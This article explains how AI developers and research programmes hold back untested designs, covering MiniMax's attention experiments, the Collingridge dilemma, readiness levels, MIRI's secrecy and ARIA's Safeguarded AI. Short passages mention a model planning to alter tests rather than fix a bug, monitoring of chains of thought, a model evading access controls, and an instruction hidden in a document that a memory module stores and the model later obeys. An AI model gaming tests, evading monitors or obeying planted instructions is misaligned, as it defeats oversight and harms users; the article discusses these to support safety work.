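# How AI research programmes hold back untested designs until evidence supports building them

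## The steps from an idea to a deployed system

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often have designs that they could build at full size but have not. These designs may exist as mathematics, written proposals or experiments on very small models. Holding a design back means stopping at one of these stages until evidence supports going further. A company may do this because it doubts that a cheaper design works as well as the standard one, while a research group may fear that a working system would be dangerous. Known cases range from theories that nobody has built to training runs that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, interrupted in 2026.

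### Theory, design and implementation

A house that stores the sun's heat in a tank of water by day and releases it at night illustrates the difference between a theory, a design and an implementation. The theory is that a certain volume of water, warmed by a certain number of degrees, holds enough energy for a winter night. The design is the drawings, which specify the size of the tank, the route of the pipes and the thickness of the insulation. The implementation is the house itself. Arithmetic can refute the theory, and an engineer can find a mistake in the drawings, but the occupants learn that a valve sticks only by spending a winter in the house.

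*Thoughts on Architecture* (Rosenbloom, 2023) traces the distinction between a design and its implementation through buildings, computers and programs that imitate a mind. A design is a description, and an implementation realises it. Each of the earliest computers had its own instruction set. Engineers later separated the instruction set from the machine, so that one design could have many implementations. A developer that declines to build a published design therefore does not prevent others from building it.

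An implementation also contains what Rosenbloom calls "implementation details", which a program needs to run but which aren't part of the theory. He observes that research programs seldom come with a separate design, so the line between theory and detail stays fuzzy. This can make it hard to tell whether a small prototype worked or failed because of the theory or because of a detail.

In current AI, "architecture" means which operations a model performs, in what order, and how information passes between them. Training adjusts the numbers used in those operations but doesn't change the architecture.

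### How current models work

Most leading models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which lets each vector draw information from other positions in the text, so the vector for a pronoun can include information about the name it refers to. A second operation then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again. M2, a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, has 62 layers, according to the technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The number of layers limits how many computing steps the model can perform in sequence before it produces a token. Looped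 models raise this limit by reusing the same layers.

A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm changes the weights to make the correct token more probable. M2 was pretrained on 29.2 trillion tokens. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a programming exercise, the score may record only whether the code passes its tests.

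Developers have also trained recent models to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube", while a reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

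Developers read chains of thought because a final answer reveals little about how the model reached it. If a model repairing a program plans to change the tests instead of fixing the bug, the plan may appear in the text, and a person or a second model can catch it. But the text may be incomplete or misleading, since it doesn't have to match the computation in the model's layers. The method also depends on the architecture, because a model that did more of its reasoning in vectors instead of text would leave less to read.

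What monitors find in a model's chain of thought can become evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power and offshore oil wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. The main claim might be that a company's programmers can use a new model on internal code without serious risk. Test results support narrower claims, such as that the model cannot get past the access controls and that monitoring would catch an attempt, and these support the main claim. If the claim about monitoring relies on chains of thought and the next design writes down less of its reasoning, the developer needs a new argument, even if the new model does well on every other test.

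### Seven steps

A design that reaches the public typically passes through seven steps, though developers merge or skip some. Engineers in other fields grade similar progress with numbered readiness levels.

| Step | New evidence | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Written proposal | Whether the idea is consistent, and what its mathematics implies | Anyone who reads it can try to build it |
| Toy experiment | Whether the mechanism works at all, on a puzzle or a tiny model | Little direct danger; a result that misleads later decisions |
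| Mid-sized trained model | How the design compares with the standard one on ordinary tests | Working code and a training recipe that others can copy |
| Frontier training run | Abilities and faults that appear only at full size | Very large expense; a highly capable model that could do harm during tests or fall to thieves |
| Internal deployment | Behaviour over long, real tasks with real tools | Access to the developer's own code and computers |
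| Limited access | What outside users and testers find | Misuse or leaks by a few; the first customers come to depend on the model |
| General release | Effects across a whole population of users | Harm at scale, and wide dependence |

Costs rise most sharply at the frontier training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Whoever approves such a run wants the best forecast that cheap experiments can give. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) treats this as an investment decision, in which developers use a small model to estimate the return on a large one before committing the resources.

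Danger can begin well before general release, because a company that gives a new model to its own engineers has already deployed it, perhaps with access that no customer would get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the public and policymakers know particularly little about this internal use. After general release, a company can still switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that it has published, and whoever downloads them can remove the safeguards more easily.

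### Evidence that only building can supply

The main difficulty is that much of the evidence about a design comes only from building some version of it. MiniMax's work on attention illustrates this, although the concerns there were quality and cost rather than safety.

In full attention, the standard form, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Some variants reduce the computation by making fewer comparisons, and MiniMax combined one of them with full attention in an earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01. Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small hybrid models did as well as pure full attention on the usual leaderboards. At a larger scale, the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where an answer requires several facts in a chain. The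 team then devised substitute measures for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but did not know whether those measures would still track real performance at an even larger scale. "You never really know what's going to happen until you scale up," Sun writes. LMSYS (2025) retells this account and describes a vicious cycle in which each newly found flaw leads to another substitute measure with the same uncertainty, but it offers no independent test.

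*The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports another attempt, this time at M2's own size. The team continued pretraining with a sliding window in part of the attention, which limited how much earlier text that part could use. On a word-extraction test with texts of 32,000 tokens, both this hybrid and full attention scored 99. At 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the hybrid 72. Full attention scored 85.5 on a broad test of knowledge and the hybrid 85.6, and both scored 60.3 on a mathematics test. Tests on short texts alone would have given almost no reason to hold back the hybrid, which needs less computation.

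Sun attributes the failure to attention patterns that the model had formed early in pretraining and that later training could hardly change. A model trained with sliding windows from the start might therefore do better, but testing this would require paying for another training run.

Small experiments can be useful for predicting results at larger scales. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites researchers who accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters (its weights) from models that used a thousandth of the compute. According to the same paper, however, small models alone cannot establish whether a finding holds at a larger scale, so researchers also have to test it on larger models.

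*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more optimistic about small experiments. It attributes much of the distrust of them to a neglected fact, that small models are far more sensitive to their hyperparameters. These are the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as how quickly the weights change. A careless comparison of designs may therefore measure the effect of the settings instead. The paper argues that careful researchers can already use small experiments to study model designs, but that such experiments still have limited power to predict large-scale outcomes for questions about training data.

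A small model can support a forecast about a quantity that changes smoothly with size, provided someone has checked the trend at larger sizes. It is a much weaker guide to an ability that small models lack, or to a weakness that nobody thought to measure. Many safety questions involve such abilities or weaknesses. For example, a model too weak to get around an access control gives little evidence about what a stronger one would do. Tests of the full-size model also have limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

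### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described the general form of this problem in 1980. People can control a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms then to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become expensive and slow. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the dilemma to AI and quotes his summary of the first half: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

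Collingridge called the second half of his dilemma entrenchment, and attention in transformers is already an example. The software for training and serving models suits full attention far better than the alternatives. Sun lists standard techniques for making models fast and cheap to run, such as reusing stored work from earlier in a conversation, that engineers had not yet adapted to the newer forms of attention. A new design therefore starts at a disadvantage unrelated to its merit. If it becomes the standard, it will have the same advantage over later designs, including any safer ones.

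Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as hopeless. He advised keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies whose errors are quick to discover and cheap to correct, and managing entrenchment. He thought competition made this harder because rivals racing along one path stop looking at others. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling find that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage much less with his remedies. They also fault him for not saying how to identify the people a technology affects or how to give them real influence.

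Experience counts against the bleakest reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, divides the dilemma into conditions of knowledge and conditions of control, and finds that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Its most relevant examples are risks from research: early experiments with recombinant DNA, work to make dangerous influenza viruses spread between mammals, and new particle colliders. Experts disagreed about whether catastrophe was even possible, but control was strong because the researchers formed small, close networks and much of the work depended on public money. In both biological cases, a moratorium stopped experiments while experts assessed the danger. The article concedes that the absence of disaster may have been luck. Frontier AI has less of this protection because competing private companies pay for the largest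 training runs.

### Two errors and four questions

A developer can build an untested design too soon or hold it back too long. If it builds too soon, it at least wastes a training run, and at worst discovers a fault only through the damage it causes, after customers and its own staff have come to rely on the system. If it waits too long, users go without something better or cheaper, the developer misses what it could learn only from a working version, and a less careful rival may get there first. Waiting too long is harder to notice, because the developer would usually have had to take the next step to find out that its caution was unnecessary.

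Governments face a related choice, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Collingridge's advice gives at least a rough way to weigh these errors, by how long a mistake would take to discover and how hard it would be to undo. A laboratory that postpones a toy experiment gets its results later but can still run it next year, whereas it can never take back published weights.

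Four questions help compare cases of restraint: what people held back, who decided, what evidence they required before going further, and whether the restraint lasted. MiniMax's own developers chose to keep forms of attention that need less computation out of M2. They wanted a variant that reliably matched full attention in production, across reasoning, coding and agentic tasks, and they found none. The restraint lasted until the next generation, M3, which followed in 2026 and uses a new form of sparse attention. By MiniMax's own account, this preserves quality and cuts the computation per token to a twentieth of M2's on texts of a million tokens.

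## Stage gates and readiness levels

MiniMax's researchers set their own standard for how good a form of attention that needs less compute had to be, and no outside body could make them wait. Engineers and research funders have two more formal methods, stage gates and readiness levels. A stage gate stops a project at the end of a stage until named reviewers have compared the results with criteria set in advance. Some researchers propose similar phases for work on machine consciousness. Readiness levels grade how far a technology has come in testing, so a team can see what evidence is still missing. A programme can combine the two by requiring a team to pass a gate to reach each new level.

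### The SPICE balloon

Companies first used stage gates to develop products. Managers funded the next stage only if the product still looked feasible and likely to sell. In 2011 British research councils, the public bodies that fund science, adapted the method for the SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) project. Its researchers were studying whether reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth, as particles from large volcanic eruptions do. One idea was to pump the particles up a hose attached to a balloon at about 20 kilometres. The team planned to fly a tethered balloon and hose at 1 kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk, spraying water from the hose, to learn how the equipment moves in the wind.

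The water would have had no effect on the climate. But the flight would have been a first step outdoors towards a technology that could alter weather across the world, and the councils did not want to judge it on safety alone. They made it conditional on a review by an independent panel, which met in June 2011. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, describe the process from close quarters, since Macnaghten chaired the panel. It had five criteria:

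1. The team had identified the risks of the test and was managing them, and the remaining risks were acceptable.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team had communicated the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
4. The team had described the possible applications and impacts, and had a way to review them later.
5. The team had a way to find out what the public and interested groups thought.

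The panel judged the first two criteria met and asked for more work on the other three. The engineers had made a good case that the balloon would not hurt anyone, but they had done less to explain where the research might lead or consult people outside it. In September 2011 the councils postponed the flight so that the team could do that work. Environmental groups were campaigning against the test at about the same time.

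In May 2012 the team itself cancelled the flight. Matthew Watson, who led the project, cited the lack of agreed rules for such experiments and a patent application for the delivery method. People connected with the project had filed the application before the project began, which created a possible conflict of interest. The modelling and laboratory work continued.

The gate therefore delayed the test but did not cancel it. Without the gate, the balloon might well have flown before the patent dispute became public. But none of the five criteria mentioned ownership, so a project with the same conflict of interest could have passed. The effects of the gate and the dispute are hard to separate completely, because anyone who asks about future applications soon has to ask who would control them.

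### From spacecraft to machine learning

NASA devised readiness levels in the 1970s to judge whether technologies were mature enough for space, and settled on a scale of nine levels in the 1990s, according to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022). *A Semiautomated Classification System for Producing Service Directories*, a study of software for health and social care, lists the levels. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported basic principles. At level 4 they have validated a component in a laboratory, and at level 7 they have demonstrated a prototype in space. A system reaches level 9 only through successful missions. At higher levels, the test is generally closer to the conditions of use.

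*Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020) adapted the scale to machine learning and added a level 0 for pure theory. A larger group expanded this version into the Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL), which *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes in full. The group considers NASA's process overkill for most software, but thinks machine-learning teams go too far the other way by testing models on a handful of selected datasets and then rushing them into products.

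The table lists the main work at each level and what the team needs before moving on. "Stakeholders" are people who are responsible for the product or have an interest in it, such as managers, engineers and users.

| Level | Work | Who reviews or decides | What the team needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Mathematics, reading and planning | The head of the research team alone | Stated hypotheses and a research plan |
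| 1. Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on particular properties, with sample or artificial data | Fellow researchers | Rigorous experiments, whatever the results |
| 2. Proof of principle | Tests in simulated settings close to real ones | The research and development team | Reproducible evidence for its earlier claims; a research requirements document |
| 3. System development | Turning research code into a sound prototype | Colleagues from applied AI and engineering join | Clean, documented code with its own tests |
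| 4. Proof of concept | Trials of possible uses on real data | Product managers and others outside research join | A useful application; a review of security and privacy |
| 5. Capability | Handing the technology from research to product development | A group from several disciplines, with stakeholders | Every check in the research requirements; draft product requirements |
| 6. Application development | Writing product-quality code for defined uses | Team leads, with engineers and product managers | Agreed product requirements; legal compliance |
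| 7. Integration | Connecting the technology to existing systems | Infrastructure and AI engineers, with quality assurance staff | Tests of data, faults and critical scenarios |
| 8. Mission-ready | Trials of the final form under expected conditions | Representatives of all stakeholders | A check of every requirement; a decision to deploy |
| 9. Deployment | Monitoring and updating | Owners and other stakeholders, at regular intervals | Continuing evidence that the system still works |

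Lavin and Renard follow one algorithm through all ten levels. It performs Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding the best settings when each trial takes a lot of resources. At level 0 the researchers derived a new formula for choosing which settings to try next. They tested it on small two-dimensional problems at level 1 and checked at level 2 that it converged on an answer. At level 3 they rewrote the code. They did not look for a use until level 4, when the options they considered included drug molecules and resource-intensive simulations. They chose engineering design at level 5 and, at level 6, the problem of turning solar panels through the day. Engineers then connected the algorithm to existing software and data, and at level 8 they tried it on a client's data and showed a trial version to target users. Records from the deployed system led to ideas for new features and new research.

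The team starts a document called a TRL Card at level 0 and adds to it at each later level. The card lists the owners, the reviewers and the versions of the code, models and data. It also includes what the developers know but might not think to tell anyone else, such as the model's assumptions and the cases it handles badly. Lavin and colleagues show a card for software, then at level 4, that helps experts examine brain tissue. The software was more than 97% accurate on the five main types of brain cancer. But the card also recorded that the software relied on images from exactly the same sensors as in training, that a human expert had to take part, and that nobody had validated it for other diseases. An engineer who saw only the accuracy figure could easily have connected the software to a different scanner.

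From level 2, the team also keeps a requirements document. Each requirement needs a verification step, which checks that the product meets its specification, and a validation step, which checks that the product does what its users need. For example, a program that finds every unusual patch on a slide, as specified, would pass verification but fail validation if the pathologist needs to know which patches are dangerous.

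### When work goes back

The methods section of *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, describes the reviews more fully. The team presents its work and the evidence for each requirement. The reviewers either pass the technology to the next level or list the tasks that remain, and they can also send part of it back. After a successful review, the team spends a day or two discussing what went wrong and how to improve the process.

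Lavin and colleagues call a return to a lower level a "switchback". The component must then pass the intervening reviews again. A switchback may follow a discovery, such as when engineers connect two parts and find that one lacks something it needs. Reviewers may also order one, often because priorities or funds have changed rather than because of a technical fault. Other switchbacks are planned from the start, including one from level 4 to level 2 for further research. Anyone who changes a component of a deployed system must take it back to level 7 or earlier.

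A switchback, which returns work to an earlier readiness level, can hold back one part of a project while the rest continues. NASA's CAMS project watches for meteors with hundreds of security cameras and uses a model to separate the meteors from other objects, such as planes and clouds. At level 8, the team tried a method of learning from unlabelled images. It scored slightly better on the deployment tests, but the team moved it back to level 7 for the next version and went ahead with the rest.

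Teams may start partway up the scale. A company that uses a ready-made image-recognition model could start at level 3, but it must not skip any level after that. According to Lavin and colleagues, companies usually take a pretrained model, train it a little further on their own data and deploy it, which skips levels 5 to 7.

### The least ready part

Most machine-learning systems have many parts, and MLTRL gives the whole system the level of its least ready part. A system with parts at levels 9, 8 and 3 is at level 3. Averaging the levels would give a higher number, even though the untested part could still make the whole system fail.

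An assistant might combine a well-tested language model with a new memory module. Customers have used the language model for a year, and its owners monitor it, so it is at level 9. The module saves facts from one conversation and retrieves them in later ones. Its designers have tried it only on invented conversations, so it is at level 2. The assistant takes the lower of the two levels, 2, although their average is 5.5, so further work on the language model cannot raise the assistant's level.

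The team has to take the module up through the levels, rewriting the code at level 3. At level 4 the team needs real conversations, which may reveal that people mention their illnesses, change their minds or share an account with a relative. Reviewers at this level consider privacy, so they should ask whether one person's details could reach another. Later the team tests how the module behaves when its store is full or contains contradictory facts.

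Even a mature module would not guarantee a mature assistant. If someone hid an instruction in a document, the module might save it and the language model might obey it a week later. Separate tests of the two parts could miss this. The level of the least ready part is better treated as an upper limit on the assistant's level, since the parts may be ready before their combination is. Lavin and colleagues built an app that recognises rubbish for recycling, using an established vision model and an established tool for generating artificial images, and still had many problems combining them. A slight decline in the vision model's performance might hardly matter until an unusual picture made the whole app fail.

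The rule also assumes that the parts of a system can be graded separately. Engineers can do this for a memory module if it has its own code and a clear connection to the model. A change to the model's internal architecture is harder to grade separately, because training adjusts all the weights together. A cautious assessor would therefore give the whole model the readiness level of the new design, even if its other components have been in use for years.

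### Evidence of use

The published evidence that MLTRL works comes mainly from the people who designed it. Lavin and colleagues credit its reviews with catching problems in CAMS, such as how few of the objects in the images were meteors, and think the team would probably have missed the fixes without the reviews. They may be right, but they do not compare CAMS with a similar project that lacked the reviews. Their other cases, including a particle-physics simulator and a medical diagnosis program, also lack such a comparison.

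Medicine commonly uses some form of readiness levels, though mostly to grade published research. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* rates studies on a scale adapted to machine learning and chooses the lower level when a study reports too little to decide. *Machine Learning for Cardiovascular Outcomes From Wearable Data* uses a version from intensive care to examine why tools that perform well in studies do not seem to reach working health systems. A low grade in such a review doesn't stop anyone from continuing, but readiness levels can matter more when funders use them. *Emerging technologies for monitoring breast cancer response to neoadjuvant chemotherapy* notes that they have helped determine eligibility for grants supported by UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body.

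MLTRL changed between 2020 and 2021. In 2020 Lavin and Renard wrote that an organisation would ideally have an ethics review, which they placed at level 4. By 2021 Lavin and colleagues wanted an ethics checklist at every review. They also added guidance on data at each level and let a ready-made vision model start at level 3 instead of level 4.

### Mature and dangerous

A high readiness level means that people have tested a technology thoroughly for its intended use, but that use may still be harmful. A program that finds weaknesses in other people's computers could reach level 9 after years of reliable service, and it would be more dangerous than a clumsy prototype at level 3.

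MLTRL includes an estimate of risk. For each requirement, Lavin and colleagues multiply the probability of failure by the value of the component, a whole number from 1 to 10. A vital component with a value of 10 and a one in a thousand chance of failure scores 0.01. A trivial one with a value of 1 and a one in fifty chance scores 0.02, so it ranks higher. The scale represents disasters poorly because the most important component can count for only ten times as much as the least important. The American military's matrix, which Hobbs and colleagues reproduce, avoids this problem. It rates any event that could kill someone as at least medium risk, however improbable, unless engineers eliminate the hazard.

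Both methods start from something going wrong, so the MLTRL formula gives no weight to harm from a component that meets its requirements. Reviewers could raise such harm under the ethics checklist, and at level 4 they are supposed to discuss possible harm from the model. But each organisation writes its own checklist, and most reviewers come from the organisation or have an interest in the product. Lavin and colleagues compare the scale to "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot", and don't claim that it can replace judgement.

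A successful flight would have raised the SPICE balloon's readiness level, since the engineers would have tested their hose in real wind. The panel's last two criteria concerned how people might use the finished technology and what others thought of it, questions that become more pressing as the engineering improves.

Some researchers have added measures to the readiness levels. Hobbs and colleagues, who work on spacecraft that make their own decisions, argue that NASA's scale assumed a human controller with values and an understanding of context, so they use a second scale for trust. At its first level, the designer finds the system's expected performance acceptable. At the third, a tester finds its actual performance acceptable and understandable, and at the ninth the whole community of operators does, including in conditions known to cause errors. High trust in an immature system is overconfidence.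 *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* keeps the single scale but adds six other measures, such as whether people can interpret the model and whether researchers validated it elsewhere. These measures give a fuller picture, but operators might trust and understand a system that is very dangerous to everyone else.

### General-purpose models

MLTRL suits a system with a defined use, such as spotting meteors. From level 4 onwards, nearly every review depends on that use, because the team needs data that represents it, requirements that describe it and tests of its most important scenarios. Meeting these needs is harder when the same language model may draft letters, write programs and answer medical questions. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with autonomous spacecraft, which must behave well in a wide and often poorly defined range of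 circumstances.

A developer could grade each use of a model separately. A model might be at level 9 for drafting letters but at level 4 for medical advice, and the developer would have to take medical advice through the remaining levels before offering it. Lavin and colleagues think the short descriptions published with language models on Hugging Face are too simple for systems with such serious consequences.

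Grading each use separately would cover only the uses someone had listed. A general-purpose model may also have abilities that nobody asked for, and its developer may not know about them until after training. MLTRL has no level for this stage. Its hardest gate is at level 5, where an organisation commits resources to turning research into a product, but the developer of a frontier model may make its largest commitment earlier, when it starts the training run. No level requires a trial on a larger model either, although MiniMax's hybrid attention did well in small models and showed its deficits only at a larger scale.

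Internal use raises a similar problem. At level 6, Lavin and colleagues distinguish internal from external deployment, but mainly because the two place different demands on the software. In the solar-panel project, staff built an application for internal use at this level, two levels before the final decision to deploy. That order is sensible for a program that turns solar panels, but a more capable model could do damage inside the company before the level 8 review. This is one reason frontier developers have set their own gates before training and internal use.

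## Research programmes that put theory first

On the readiness scale for machine learning, theory is only the first level, and the head of a research team can alone approve the move to the next. Some researchers think that powerful AI needs much more theory before anyone builds it. They fear that a system more capable than people could pursue goals its developers never intended, and that tests of the finished system would reveal this too late.

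Three programmes have tried to work out in advance how to make such a system safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, looked for new foundations for AI and kept most of its results private. Safeguarded AI, funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to let an AI system act only after a mathematical check had shown that the risk was low. Scientist AI, a project of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his organisation LawZero, aims to build a system that makes predictions but has no goals.

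### MIRI's private results

MIRI works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. It published its first research agenda in 2014 and began a second line of work in 2017. In *2018 Update*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), described the purpose of both as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not explain how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, but later concepts explained it, and a student can now learn them. Soares believed that people who spoke of "aiming" a powerful AI system at a task were about as confused as those mathematicians.

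Logical induction, a theoretical method for giving sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, is an example of the kind of result MIRI wanted. Programmers had no use for it, but Soares valued it because nobody could have written down any such method a few years earlier.

The work that began in 2017 added software experiments. Its most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the procedure that gradually adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. Soares worried that this procedure could produce a capable system whose internal goals differed from the ones it was trained on. Evolution similarly selected humans for leaving offspring, yet they invented birth control. MIRI wanted methods that people could understand and direct from the start, even if these methods would not be able to classify images any time soon.

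In 2018 MIRI announced that most of this research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. MIRI therefore held back mostly ideas and small programs.

Soares gave several reasons, the most serious being that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful systems. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result, so a user knows how large the error can be. It doesn't make computers faster, and publishing it is harmless. Probability theory alone doesn't enable a computer to recognise a cat, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which of the two a new idea would resemble, so he favoured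 long delays.

Soares also thought that secrecy helped people think. Researchers had told MIRI that they shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet examined. They said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Under the policy, researchers could share an idea with colleagues at once and consider its dangers only when someone wanted to publish it. Finally, explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and, in his experience, did little good.

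The evidence for these benefits was thin, consisting mainly of researchers' accounts of their own retreats. Soares said openly that he expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people and judge their abilities, donors would see less of what they were paying for, and researchers elsewhere could not build on the results or correct them.

The loss of criticism looks like the most damaging consequence for this kind of research. Soares himself said that outsiders had to judge the work mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. A programme with so little experimental feedback needs people who will challenge its arguments, but members of a closed group tend to accept them already. Soares replied that scientists in small or isolated groups had often made advances of this sort. He cited Michael Faraday, who filled notebooks with observations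 of electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. But Maxwell did this by reading Faraday, so the example also supports publishing early.

MIRI was still able to recruit staff and raise money. It reported hiring eight research staff in two years, with a ninth about to start, against a target of around ten (MIRI, 2019). In 2020, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million.

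In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares's verdict that the research project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of its originators, had enough hope left to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute would scale back the work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI's other theoretical work continued, including public work on how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider.

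Secrecy may not have caused this outcome, since open research on hard problems fails too. But it makes Soares's question about the cause much harder to answer. If MIRI had published the work, other mathematicians could have looked for a mistake, or found that the theory was sound and the problem was just difficult.

### A gatekeeper for AI

Safeguarded AI belongs to a family of methods that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) calls "guaranteed safe". Each method has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model.

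Dalrymple (2024), the programme's first director, explains in *Safeguarded AI* why ordinary tests are not enough. Testers can try only a finite set of questions, while users may ask others or connect the model to software that calls it repeatedly. Tests can reveal problems, but passing them gives little evidence about the cases nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a bound on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite family of starting conditions, enforced by a safeguard he called a gatekeeper.

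One of his proposed applications was balancing an electricity grid. There the gatekeeper would work roughly as follows.

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a world model of the grid, covering demand, power stations, equipment failures and whatever else could lead to harm. People audit it.
2. The people affected help to set the specification. It might limit the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
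3. Developers adapt a powerful general model into a controller for the grid, choosing a form that is easy to verify.
4. Another AI model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. It supplies a certificate, which a small and simple program checks.
5. If the certificate passes, the controller may run. Software keeps comparing the real grid with the world model. A more cautious backup controller takes over whenever verification of the main controller fails.

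One type of certificate on Dalrymple's list uses a quantity called a supermartingale. In a simple version, someone finds a formula that gives every state of the grid a danger score. The score is never negative, and it is at most 0.001 at the start and at least 1 in every harmful state. The proof then shows that, from any state, the expected score at the next moment is no higher than the present one. The grid therefore has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever reaching a harmful state, since a larger chance would push the expected score above 0.001.

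Finding a proof certificate may be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, so Dalrymple was willing to use an AI model that nobody fully trusts to search for it. A faulty model could waste time by proposing bad certificates, but the checker would reject them. Some designs for self-rewriting programs also require a proof, although there it concerns a change to the program's own code.

A certificate is only as reliable as the world model behind it. If the engineers forgot that attackers could switch off thousands of home batteries at once, the grid could fail even though the proof was valid. Dalrymple's partial answers included requiring the proof to hold for the worst case where nobody could put a probability on an event, and monitoring the real grid, which might reveal behaviour the model did not allow. He also limited the early demonstrations to fields that scientists already understand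 in principle. Success in those fields would not show how to model a chatbot's effects on millions of people.

Dalrymple also loosened his use of the word "guaranteed". By version 1.1 of his thesis, he accepted some methods whose estimates of the probability of harm are certain to be right only in the limit of infinite computation, but he required adversarial training alongside them. Such methods may be far more practical, though an estimate from a finite run could still be wrong.

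### ARIA's plan and its revision

ARIA backed the programme with £59 million and divided it into three technical areas (TAs). Dalrymple assigned each area a common objection to refute: that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that a system trained to meet such a specification could not compete, and that nobody would use it.

| Original area | Task | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | A language for world models, specifications and proofs; the software and interfaces to use it; ways for affected people to agree on acceptable risks | Larger, with the new name Tooling |
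| TA2, Machine Learning | AI that helps write world models, finds proofs and trains controllers that people can verify | Cancelled, with £18 million moved to tooling |
| TA3, Applications | Working systems for uses such as power grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Now called TA2, with an initial focus on cybersecurity |

The theorists received money first. Dalrymple had planned to fund applications last, but outside experts persuaded him to fund small studies of them earlier, so that future users could say what they needed before the tools were finalised.

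The programme's machine learning work was to have two phases. In Phase 1, which opened in April 2025, ARIA (2025) offered teams money to prepare full proposals. Phase 2 opened in June and offered a single £18 million grant, almost a third of the programme's budget, for work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027 (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2025). The recipient had to be a British non-profit body with strong security, a board committed to the public interest and at least £3.6 million from other funders.

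ARIA wanted to prevent leaks from this area. Dalrymple expected success to make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents, so he wanted even most of the concrete ideas for algorithms to stay secret. The scaffolding would be public by default, because people in different countries would need to check one another's certificates. This way, ARIA could get outside criticism of the theory while protecting the work it considered dangerous, a compromise that MIRI's broader policy didn't offer.

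The plan put theory first but allowed other work to begin before the theory was finished. The theorists had until September 2026 to complete the modelling and proof language, some months after the machine-learning team was due to start. The software was due a year later, and the first deployable products by the end of 2027. The programme's director already expected AI to advance quickly, and the schedule fit that expectation.

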